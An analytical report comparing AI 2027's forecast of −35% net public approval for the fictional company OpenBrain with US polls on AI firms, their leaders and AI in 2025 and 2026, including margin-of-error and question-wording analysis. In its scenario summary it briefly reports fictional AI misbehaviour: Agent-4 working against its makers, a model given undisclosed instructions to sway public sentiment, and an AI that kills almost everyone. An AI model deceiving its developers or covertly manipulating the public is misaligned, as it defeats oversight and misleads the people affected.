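# AI 2027's forecast of public disapproval of the leading AI company, compared with polling in 2025 and 2026

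## What AI 2027 predicted about public opinion, and what −35% means

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario that follows the development of AI from mid-2025 to 2030, much of it month by month. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, a blogger; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company, invented to avoid singling out a real one, that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain builds a series of models called Agents and uses them to speed up its own research. In one of the story's two endings, it reaches superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) by the end of 2027. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President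 JD Vance had read the scenario, and that the AI Futures Project later proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

AI 2027 is mostly about computing power, the speed of research, espionage, and whether the models' goals match their makers'. It has only a few sentences on public opinion, but one gives an unusually exact number, a net approval of −35% for OpenBrain in July 2027. Net approval is the percentage of people who approve minus the percentage who disapprove, with the unsure counted in the total. Here 25% approve, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure.

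### The public's reaction, in date order

The wider public first reacts in late 2026. OpenBrain has released a cheap model, AI has taken some jobs and created others, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. Many people fear that the next wave of models will take their jobs, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington. AI 2027 gives no approval figure for 2026.

In July 2027 OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) and releases Agent-3-mini to the public. The model outperforms the company's typical employee and costs a tenth as much as the full Agent-3. Hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped. AI 2027 says Americans still regard AI as "a Big Tech plot to steal their jobs" and puts OpenBrain's net approval at −35%, with most people disapproving of the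 company. Its product is popular anyway. People use it for remote work and games, and 10% of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI a close friend.

By August, the White House understands that AI is deeply unpopular. Officials respond with job training programmes and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and keep racing China.

In October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo describing signs that Agent-4, a model the public has never heard of, is working against its makers. A massive backlash follows, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help amplify. Congress issues subpoenas, many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country.

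The −35% therefore comes three months before the leak. In July 2027 there has been no scandal, and nobody outside a small circle knows about Agent-4. The disapproval comes from concern about jobs and dislike of large technology firms. Because the forecast is for 2027, a 2026 poll showing less disapproval does not contradict it. Such a poll can only show how much further opinion would have to fall to reach −35%.

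AI 2027 adds a one-sentence footnote to its August claim that AI is deeply unpopular, stating that OpenBrain's net favourability is falling towards −40%. This figure is part of the fictional scenario, and AI 2027 cites no survey for it. The footnote is about a company, while the claim in the main text is about AI. It also gives net favourability, while the July figure was for approval, which is a different poll question.

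After October the story splits, and the two endings treat the public quite differently. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Most Americans favour negotiating with China in November 2027, the government declines, and by the holidays the mood is one of "incredible optimism" because the economy is booming and new apps are everywhere. By mid-2028 people are losing their jobs and are happy about it, since AI systems manage the transition so well. (The AI later kills almost everyone.)

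In the slowdown ending, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes to reassess, but this does not satisfy the public. AI tops Gallup's most important problem poll for the first time, at 20%. Job losses accelerate in early 2028. By March 2028, AI is voters' top issue, most people want it to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%. In May, the company releases a superhuman model with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. Optimism returns only in July, after a treaty with China.

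The −20% rating is 15 points better than the July 2027 figure, even though more people have lost work and AI matters far more to voters. AI 2027 does not explain the improvement. Perhaps the company earns some credit for slowing down. In the scenario, a company's approval can therefore rise while AI becomes a more pressing issue.

### The causal story behind the number

The forecast implies that people will disapprove of the leading AI company because they fear for their jobs as AI becomes able to do much white-collar work, and because their existing distrust of large technology companies affects how they see the new products.

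AI 2027 argues for the first link at length. It extrapolates from benchmark scores and from the length of coding tasks that models can finish. Separate forecasts on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security support the scenario, but none covers public opinion.

AI 2027 gives numbers for the link from AI capability to job fear, but little argument. In another footnote, by October 2027 AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, while unemployment has risen 1% over the year and is still well within its historic range. If that is right, fear of job loss far exceeds measured job loss, and −35% does not require mass unemployment, which makes the forecast easier to fulfil than it first looks.

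AI 2027 mentions distrust of Big Tech in a single clause. The word "still" in that clause suggests that the scenario treats the distrust as an old attitude, which the July release does not change. AI 2027 does not explain the last link, which is why 60% disapprove rather than 45% or 75%. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The split may have come from one of those, or from a guess based on the ratings of existing firms, but AI 2027 does not trace it to any of them.

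That last link is also the most doubtful. Someone can dread what AI will do to the job market and still think well of the company that makes a useful assistant. The race ending depends on a similar possibility, since more capable AI accompanies disapproval in July and delight in December. The AI's much greater skill at persuasion and managing the economy by December could reasonably explain the change, but that would mean capability alone does not determine which way opinion moves.

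The AI Futures Project did give reasons for one prediction, that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's poll in 2027, even with advanced hacking systems in existence. In *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, a blog post replying to commentators, it stood by that figure partly because the most frightening capabilities would stay secret and partly because the Gallup poll's results are hard to shift. The project's summary of the scenario argues more generally that the public is already months behind what companies have internally, and that once AI automates research, a lag of a few months will mean a huge gap in capabilities.

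The 4% and 20% figures contradict each other if both cover all of 2027, but they are consistent if the 4% describes only the months before the leak. On that reading, AI 2027 predicted that in July six in ten Americans would disapprove of OpenBrain and hardly any would call AI the country's main problem.

### The authors' caveats, and two ways to date the test

AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as substantially more grounded than what comes after. The forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends in a straight line. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research, and AI 2027 says progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than depicted. The −35% falls in this less certain period, while the Washington protest comes before it.

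In a November 2025 note added to the web version of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been its modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that its medians were somewhat later. The mode can be much earlier than the median because a story in which nothing unexpected goes wrong may be likelier than any other single story, while the many possible delays together push the median back. Max Harms made this point in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He put the median at around 2030 or 2031 and predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

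The first assessment of the scenario's predictions, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), estimated that quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For instance, the best model of mid-2025 scored 74.5% on a standard coding benchmark, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The quantitative items the post discusses are benchmarks, coding time horizons, revenue and valuation, research speed-up and computing power. Public opinion is not among them, which is unsurprising because the scenario makes no forecast of public approval for 2025. The 65% figure therefore doesn't directly measure whether disapproval is on schedule.

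One way to test the forecast is to poll Americans in July 2027, the date AI 2027 gives, and compare the result with the prediction. Using that date leaves no room to argue afterwards about when the test should have taken place.

The other way is to wait for the event that accompanies the −35%, a release comparable to Agent-3-mini. The model would have to be open to the public, better than the typical employee of a leading AI company, cheap enough for wide use, and announced as AGI. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 27 months between publication and July 2027 stretch until about September 2028. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that adjustment they moved the whole takeoff, which fills 2027 in the scenario, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The release would then come around the middle of 2029. These dates are based on data from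 2025, and faster progress in 2026 would bring them forward.

Each test has a weakness. Under the calendar test, the forecast could miss because the technology was late, without its theory of public opinion being tested. Under the event test, people will disagree about which release counts, and a forecaster can always claim that the right one hasn't happened yet. Opinion could also reach −35% well before any such release. The number would then be right, but the result would weaken the causal story, because disapproval would have arrived without the capability that was supposed to help produce it.

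### Reading a net approval of −35%

A net figure is less precise than the two percentages it comes from. Suppose a pollster asks a simple random sample of 1,000 people and gets exactly the 25/60/15 split. The usual 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points on the approving share and 3.0 points on the disapproving share. For the difference between them, the standard error is

√[(0.25 + 0.60 − 0.35²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.027,

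and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 5.3 points. A true value anywhere from −40% to −30% would be compatible with such a poll. Real surveys also weight their answers so that the sample matches the population, which usually widens the margin. If weighting left the poll with the precision of 650 people, the margin would be 6.6 points.

One poll of this size in each month could not confirm the fall from −35% in July to nearly −40% in August, because the margin of error on the change between two such polls is about 7 points.

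The share of people with no opinion matters even more. In the scenario, 85% of the public has a view of OpenBrain, which is high for a company. If only half did, and they split in the same ratio of 25 to 60, 14.7% would approve and 35.3% would disapprove. The net would be about −21%, even though people with an opinion would be just as hostile as before.

| Case | Approve | Disapprove | Unsure | Net |
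|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast for July 2027 | 25% | 60% | 15% | −35% |
| Same ratio, half the public has an opinion | 14.7% | 35.3% | 50% | −21% |
| Same ratio, unsure left out | 29.4% | 70.6% | – | −41% |

To reach −35% with half the public unsure, a company would need 42.5% disapproving and 7.5% approving, or nearly six critics for every supporter. A little-known company could hardly reach −35%, so the forecast is partly a prediction that the company will be well known. A poll that counts only people who have heard of a company will also give a more extreme number than a poll of everyone, even if attitudes are the same.

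Question wording is the remaining difficulty. An approval question asks whether people approve of how someone is doing a job. This suits presidents, whose job is fairly clear, but people asked about a company have to decide for themselves whether to judge its products, its conduct or its effect on the country. Favourability measures people's general impression, good or bad. It is the nearest substitute for approval, and AI 2027 switches between the two. Trust is about what people expect a company to do, such as handle AI responsibly or look after their data. Concern questions are usually about the technology and its effects rather than a named company. They often include a middle option such as "equally concerned and excited", which draws people away from both sides and so shrinks any net figure calculated from the remaining answers.

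The same person can answer poll questions about favorability, approval, trust and concern differently. A programmer might like a company because they use its model every day, and approve of how it has run its business, but distrust it with private code and worry a great deal about being out of work in three years. This person would count as a critic in polls on trust or concern, but as a supporter on the question behind the −35%.

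Disapproval also differs from salience, which is the weight people give an issue compared with others. Gallup measures salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list to choose from. Someone who strongly disapproves of an AI company may still name inflation.

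## Polls about AI companies, their products and their leaders

### Which real company to compare with OpenBrain

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the most capable models and nearly everyone has an opinion of it. No company clearly fits both descriptions in late 2026. OpenAI has the best-known product, ChatGPT. But Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026, weeks after ranking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. Judging by their public models, none of the three companies has a lead as large as OpenBrain's three to nine months.

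Only 15% of Americans are unsure about OpenBrain in AI 2027, so the real company compared with it should be one that most Americans have heard of. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June which AI tools on a list they had heard of. ChatGPT was known to 90%, Google's Gemini to 83% and Anthropic's Claude to 51%.

In a March 2026 survey of 2,187 registered voters, 74% had heard of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic, compared with 96% for Google (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*). The survey listed ten real technology companies and a fictional one, Moros, as a check on careless answers. Only 1.8% said they had heard of Moros, so careless answers probably did little to inflate the other figures.

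If the 26% of voters who had not heard of OpenAI gave no opinion, they alone would exceed the 15% that AI 2027 forecast would be unsure. If everyone who knew each company's name either approved or disapproved, in the forecast's ratio of 25 to 60, net approval would be about −30% for OpenAI and about −19% for Anthropic. A pollster could partly solve the name-recognition problem by describing OpenAI as the maker of ChatGPT.

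Many people who recognise a company's name have no view of it. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers when asked whether they had strong feelings about any of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

OpenAI is currently a better stand-in for OpenBrain than Anthropic is, because the forecast is about public opinion and more people know OpenAI. That could change by July 2027. Awareness of Anthropic's Claude rose by 13 percentage points in four months, according to Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*. Ratings of AI companies as a group also matter, because people who can't tell the firms apart may judge each one by their opinion of the industry.

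### The polls closest to the forecast

No poll found for this report asked a full sample of Americans whether they approve of OpenAI or Anthropic. Even AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a long June survey on AI policy, asked for favourability ratings only of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The closest substitutes are ratings of AI companies as a group and of the two firms' chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

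Echelon Insights' *The New Politics of American Business* (2026) reports a January 2026 poll in which 1,029 registered voters in the likely electorate rated companies in 13 industries. Of these voters, 35% had a favourable view of AI companies and 44% an unfavourable one, a net favourability of −9 points. More had a very unfavourable view (21%) than a very favourable one (10%). Net favourability was about −25 points among women and −23 points among people aged 65 and over.

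In June, Verasight asked whether AI companies do more good than harm. Among respondents, 27% said they do more good, 37% said more harm, and 37% said about equal amounts of both. The net is −10%, close to Echelon's figure, although the questions were worded differently and Verasight's included a middle option.

The earliest rating of Altman comes from Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult ran among 1,800 registered voters from 17 to 19 December 2025. Of these voters, 26% had a favourable opinion of him, 30% had an unfavourable one, and 44% didn't know or had no opinion. Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Before rating Altman, respondents considered seven statements about AI's effects, five of them negative, which may have made some answers less favourable.

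Four months later, in April, Verasight surveyed 2,000 adults. Altman's net rating was −10% (*Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026). Amodei's was −1%, and half the sample was unfamiliar with him (*Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026).

The table compares these ratings with the forecast. Its last column shows the positive share of people who gave a positive or negative rating, excluding those who were neutral or unsure. Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

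| Subject and poll | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Unsure or unfamiliar | Net | Positive share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, AI 2027's forecast for July 2027 | 25% | 60% | – | 15% | −35% | 29% |
| AI companies, Echelon Insights, January 2026 | 35% | 44% | – | 21% | −9% | 44% |
| AI companies (good or harm), Verasight, June 2026 | 27% | 37% | 37% | – | −10% | 42% |
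| Sam Altman, Tech Oversight, December 2025 | 26% | 30% | – | 44% | −4% | 47% |
| Sam Altman, Verasight, April 2026 | 18% | 28% | 24% | 31% | −10% | 39% |
| Dario Amodei, Verasight, April 2026 | 12% | 13% | 24% | 50% | −1% | 48% |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Tech Oversight, December 2025 | 33% | 49% | – | 18% | −16% | 40% |

Every rating is negative, but the lowest for an AI company or its chief executive is 25 points above the forecast of −35% for OpenBrain. Lack of familiarity explains only part of the gap. Among people with a positive or negative view, between 39% and 48% were positive about AI companies, Altman or Amodei, compared with 29% in the forecast. To match OpenBrain, a real company would have to lose supporters as well as become better known. Nearly as many people had a view of Zuckerberg as would have one of OpenBrain in the forecast, but his rating was less than half as negative.

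Altman's lower score in April is weak evidence of a decline. The two polls came from different firms, one covered registered voters and the other all adults, and only Verasight gave respondents a neutral option.

How far opinion would have to move also depends on which existing poll question is most like an approval question. When Verasight asked whether social media companies did more good or harm, 16% said more good and 51% said more harm, a net of −35%. By that measure, AI companies would match the forecast if they became as unpopular as social media companies already are. But Echelon Insights found that social media companies had a net favourability of +7%. Although the samples and dates differ, the 42-point gap suggests that many people have a favourable view of an industry they also think is harmful.

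### Trust in the companies and their leaders

AI companies do much worse on questions about trust. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025, 12% trusted the technology companies developing AI to give enough priority to safety, 70% distrusted them and 19% were unsure. The net of −58% is much worse than the forecast. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, though this question was fairly neutral and came first in the survey. A stronger reason for caution is that the question covered only safety.

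Verasight asked adults why AI companies have proposed rules for their own industry. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% thought they were meant to do both equally, and a third were unsure.

Pollsters often ask about leaders as a group. In *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, Ludwig (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that 33% of adults in November 2026 had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest figure for any group in the survey. The question covered technology leaders in general, so the result applies to the leaders of Meta and Amazon as much as to those of OpenAI. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll from 13 November, covered a narrower group,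 the leaders of major AI companies.

The harshest figures come from young adults. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reported a CNBC survey in which more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 said which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%, while 69% did not trust Altman. The survey measured trust on a single subject, and only among the young, although Wilkins calls the results approval ratings. The 69% probably also includes people who barely know who Altman is, since many adults in the other polls had no opinion of him.

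AI 2027 attributes part of OpenBrain's unpopularity to an old dislike of Big Tech. The low confidence in technology leaders fits that account, but Echelon Insights found that 70% of voters had a favourable view of technology companies and 10% an unfavourable one, a net rating of +60%. The term "technology companies" may make voters think of phones and laptops, while "Big Tech" suggests a few powerful firms. Still, AI companies' net rating in January 2026 was 69 points lower than that of technology companies as a whole, so a general dislike of technology firms cannot be the main reason for their poor rating.

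### Product and reputation scores

AI products get better ratings. YouGov's AI Index includes an impression score, which measures how much people who have heard of a brand like it, on net. ChatGPT scored +22.4 and Claude +15.2, against +10.4 for the average AI brand. YouGov's article gives neither the sample size nor the survey dates, so the scores can't show a trend. Claude scored higher than ChatGPT on customer satisfaction, 62.5 to 55.0, despite its lower impression score.

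The Axios Harris Poll 100 rates the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America. To choose the companies, The Harris Poll (2026) asked 6,226 people in December 2025 to name those with the best and worst reputations. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026, another 18,523 people each rated two companies, with which they were very or somewhat familiar, on six aspects of reputation. Each company had about 325 raters.

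Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in Harris's 2026 company reputation ranking, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026). OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with 1 point in 2024. Anthropic, which The Washington Times (2026) reported was on the list for the first time, had a partisan gap of 1 point. OpenAI also ranked 68th when it joined the list in 2024, with a score of 71.8 to Meta's 59.6, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). Its reputation may have changed even though its rank was the same in both years, because the companies around it changed and, according to Axios (2026), Harris refined its scoring model in 2026.

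Anthropic's high rank is based on the views of people who already knew the company, and more than half of voters had never heard of it. Those who know it are not typical of the public. Alvarez and colleagues found that awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high school education or less. Harris weighted its raters to resemble the adult population, but weighting can't add the opinions of people who don't know the company.

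Among 302 adults surveyed by Morning Consult in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude had a reputation score of 47.4, slightly below the average of 49.4 for 11 AI brands, while ChatGPT scored 58.3. Harris, by contrast, ranked Anthropic above OpenAI. The Morning Consult sample was small, and its respondents rated Claude alongside other AI tools, while Harris ranked Anthropic among companies of every kind. Neither poll measured net approval.

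In its separate tracking of ten leading AI brands, Morning Consult found that seven had lost net trust over the previous year and only Gemini had gained.

### Why products score better than their makers

One possible reason is that YouGov's impression scores leave out people who have never heard of the brand. YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) shows how much this can raise a score. Claude's net score for accuracy was 14.4 among all recent users of generative AI and 24.3 among the 59.3% who had heard of Claude. Dividing 14.4 by 0.593 gives 24.3, so the whole increase comes from leaving out people who had no view to give.

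But excluding those people can't make a negative score positive. Adjusting the impression scores by Verasight's awareness figures gives rough estimates for all adults of +20 for ChatGPT and +8 for Claude. The exclusion therefore accounts for about half of Claude's score but very little of ChatGPT's, and both estimates are still well above the −9% or −10% for AI companies.

There is better evidence that people like the tools without thinking well of the firms. In Verasight's June survey, half of adults agreed that AI had made their daily life easier, while 27% thought AI companies did more good than harm, so at least 23% found AI useful without thinking that its makers did more good than harm. Morning Consult found that 67% considered the tools themselves helpful and empowering and 53% leaned towards the view that they exploit people's data, so at least a fifth held both views. AI 2027 forecasts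 a similar split between opinions of OpenBrain and opinions of its product.

Part of the gap may exist because "AI companies" includes firms that people like less than OpenAI or Anthropic. In Slingshot Strategies' interviews, Palantir, which sells data software, and Elon Musk's xAI drew the most negative comments. A poll about OpenAI alone could therefore give a better result than Echelon's −9%.

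The effect of framing is harder to test. People may answer as customers when asked about a brand and as voters when asked about safety or government. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters in March about Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had the support of 47%, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the support of 31%. Among Democrats, 78% sided with Anthropic, compared with 14% of Republicans. That 64-point gap is much larger than the 1-point partisan gap Harris had found in the company's reputation.

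The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of framing. Change Research named a Republican official, which let people answer along party lines, and Harris finished its interviews on 3 March, just after the dispute became public. Political questions do not always favour Anthropic. When Verasight asked in June whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they did not know enough to answer.

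Verasight also tested whether naming a politician changed support for a policy. It randomly assigned half the sample to read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and the other half to read that "a Senator" had proposed it. Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it, a difference about as large as the margin of error. Because the test concerned a policy, it can't show how a political setting would change a company's rating.

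A net rating of −35% will be harder to reach if views of AI companies come to follow party lines. If half the public gave a company a net rating of zero, the other half would have to give it −70% to bring the average down to −35%. But in November 2025, Demand Progress found that net trust in the companies' commitment to safety was negative in both parties, at −70% among Democrats and −40% among Republicans.

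## Polls about AI itself, and how they moved from 2025 to 2026

### Where opinion stood in April 2025

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI shortly before or after AI 2027 appeared. Their results provide a baseline, because a forecast of change is useful only if it is more accurate than a guess of no change.

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) includes a trend table showing that 51% were more concerned and 11% more excited in 2024. In the next survey, of 5,023 adults in June 2025, the figures were 50% and 10%. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) describes that survey's methods. The net (more excited minus more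 concerned) was −40% both times, already lower than the −35% forecast for OpenBrain.

Responses to other questions were much less negative. In March 2025, 30% of the 1,132 adult citizens in a YouGov poll expected AI to have positive effects on society and 40% expected negative ones. Three months earlier, the shares were 35% and 34%. In April 2025, when AI 2027 was published, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 38% thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives and 44% thought the opposite. Attitudes had even been improving in Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, where the share saying AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

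A forecaster who assumed no change would therefore have predicted a net of −40%, −10% or −6%, depending on the question. AI 2027's statement that AI is deeply unpopular by August 2027 was arguably already true at −40%, but far from true at −10% or −6%.

### The 2026 readings

In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, noted that AI's net rating of −20% was worse than those of Donald Trump (−12%) and ICE, the immigration enforcement agency (−18%). More voters had a negative view of Trump (53%) and ICE (56%) than of AI, but AI's net rating was lower because fewer voters had a positive view of it.

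In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. In the September follow-up, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figures were 53% and 34%. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, found that 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 31% expected positive ones.

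Three more results came in May and June. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 39% said AI does more harm than good, 9% said it does more good than harm, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both. Pew Research Center interviewed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June and found 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. AIPI's June survey of 1,007 likely voters found 18% excited about the growth of AI, 56% concerned about its risks, and 19% totally neutral.

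The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put its main AI questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and to another 1,320 in June and July. Roser (2026) compared five surveys, including Annenberg's summer wave, for the website Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

Some pollsters asked about speed instead. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of the 2,140 adults AP-NORC interviewed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found majorities saying that AI was advancing too quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, found more pessimism than optimism, but most Americans wanted development slowed, not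 stopped. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options that month, 47% chose slowing down, which someone who likes AI could easily choose, and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

One poll found no net dislike of AI. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed Americans from 1 to 5 October 2026 and found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) notes that the rise came weeks after Trump held a summit with technology executives. Republicans did become much more positive, going from 47% favourable and 48% unfavourable to 54% and 39%. But the summit is a doubtful explanation, because 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

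The 10-point rise may not be real. If each of the two surveys had the precision of a random sample of 650 people, as a typical weighted poll of 1,000 might, the margin of error on the change would also be about 10 points. The rise could also be a recovery from a temporary dip in September, which followed calls from AI leaders to slow the technology down. October ratings among Republicans and among men aged 55 and over were within two points of Navigator's December 2025 figures for those groups. Either way, Navigator's result is good evidence that close to half of Americans will say they view AI favourably when asked simply whether their view is favourable or unfavourable.

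| Poll, 2026 | What people rated | Positive | Negative | Net | Positive share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Excitement or concern about AI in daily life | 9% | 52% | −43% | 15% |
| AIPI, June | Excitement about growth or concern about risks | 18% | 56% | −38% | 24% |
| Gallup, May | More good or more harm | 9% | 39% | −30% | 19% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | 55% | −21% | 38% |
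| NBC News, from Angelo, March | Positive or negative view | 26% | 46% | −20% | 36% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | 53% | −19% | 39% |
| YouGov, April | Effects on society | 31% | 46% | −15% | 40% |
| Navigator Research, October | Favourable or unfavourable view | 46% | 45% | +1% | 51% |

### Why the results range from −43% to +1%

Across the polls in the table, the negative share ranged only from 39% to 56%, while the positive share ranged from 9% to 46%. Roser attributes much of this difference to middle answer options, which leave few people on the positive side.

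Two YouGov polls taken less than a month apart show how large the effect can be. The April survey let people call AI's effects on society "neither positive nor negative", and 17% did. A poll for *The Economist* from 6 to 9 March offered "equally positive and negative" instead, and 27% chose it. In the March poll, YouGov (2026) found 47% negative, almost the same as in April, but only 16% positive, about half as many as in April. The net was −31% in March and −15% in April. The March poll's "mostly positive" is also a stronger claim than April's "somewhat positive", and may have put off people with mild views.

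Many people have mixed feelings about AI, so questions about concern and favourability can give different results. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of respondents were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. The net result among the same 1,397 people was −27% on excitement, −62% on concern and −21% on good against harm.

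Pew's −43% and NBC's −20% can't be compared directly because the polls asked different questions. Pew's respondents counted as positive only if they said their excitement outweighed their concern, while NBC's only had to say their view was positive. The positive side accounts for 17 points of the 23-point gap, so the gap doesn't mean that AI lost 23 points between March and June, or that adults are that much more hostile than registered voters. Leaving out everyone in the middle doesn't reconcile the polls either, since the positive share of those who took a side was 15% in Pew's and 36% in NBC's. A fixed correction between polls wouldn't work, because Pew's net fell by 3 points from 2025 to 2026 and Quinnipiac's by 15, so a correction that fitted one year would have been wrong the next.

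Sampling also matters. Roser compared only surveys that recruited people at random, so he left out opt-in panels such as YouGov's, which anyone can join. As a warning, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample. But sampling can't be the main reason for the spread here, because YouGov's panel gave −15% and −31% on two versions of one question, and Pew and Quinnipiac differed by more than 20 points even though both sampled at random.

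AIPI, a think tank that argues for stronger oversight of AI, put its excitement-or-concern question 24th in its survey. By then respondents had read that there is a "serious risk of losing control" of AI systems, and 84% had agreed. The earlier questions may have raised concern, but Pew got an even lower net on a similar question, so the −38% could have come from an unbiased survey.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

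The safest way to measure change is to follow one pollster's question while its wording stays the same. YouGov's question on AI's effects on society provides the longest such series. YouGov (2025) reports that the share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. It was 46% in April 2026. The share expecting positive effects showed no clear trend, going from 30% in March 2025 to 26% in June, 32% in August (YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)), 26% in January 2026 (YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026)) and 31% in April.

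From March 2025 to April 2026 the net fell 5 points, from −10% to −15%, with a low of −21% in between. YouGov put the March 2025 poll's margin of error at about 4 points for a single percentage. If the later poll was equally precise, the margin on a change in the net is about 10 points, so the 5-point fall could be chance. The 6-point rise in the negative share is about equal to its margin of error. The net fell more over the winter of 2024–25, from +1% to −10%, before AI 2027 came out.

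Growing use of AI should have made opinion more positive. In March 2025, 56% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have positive effects on society, compared with 19% of everyone else. Weekly use rose from 28% to 37% by April 2026. If the new users had become as positive as the existing ones and nothing else had changed, the positive share would have risen by about 3 points and the negative share would have fallen by about 3. The negative share instead rose by 6 points, so opinion probably worsened among weekly users, everyone else, or both. Weekly users showed signs of this as early as June 2025, when 27% were negative, up from 17% in March, and 51% were positive, down from 56%.

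Some of YouGov's other results were the same in March 2025 and April 2026. Both times, 54% described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned, and 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. YouGov (2026) found in February 2026 that 16% expected AI to have positive effects on the economy and 45% expected negative ones, with no significant change since September 2025.

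Quinnipiac recorded a much bigger shift. The share of respondents expecting AI to do more good than harm in daily life, minus the share expecting more harm, fell from −6% in April 2025 to −21% in March 2026, well beyond sampling error. Over the same period, the share with no opinion dropped from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more harm grew by 11 points. People who were making up their minds about AI seem mostly to have decided against it. By September the net figure was −19%, so the decline had stopped, or at least paused, while AI leaders themselves were issuing warnings.

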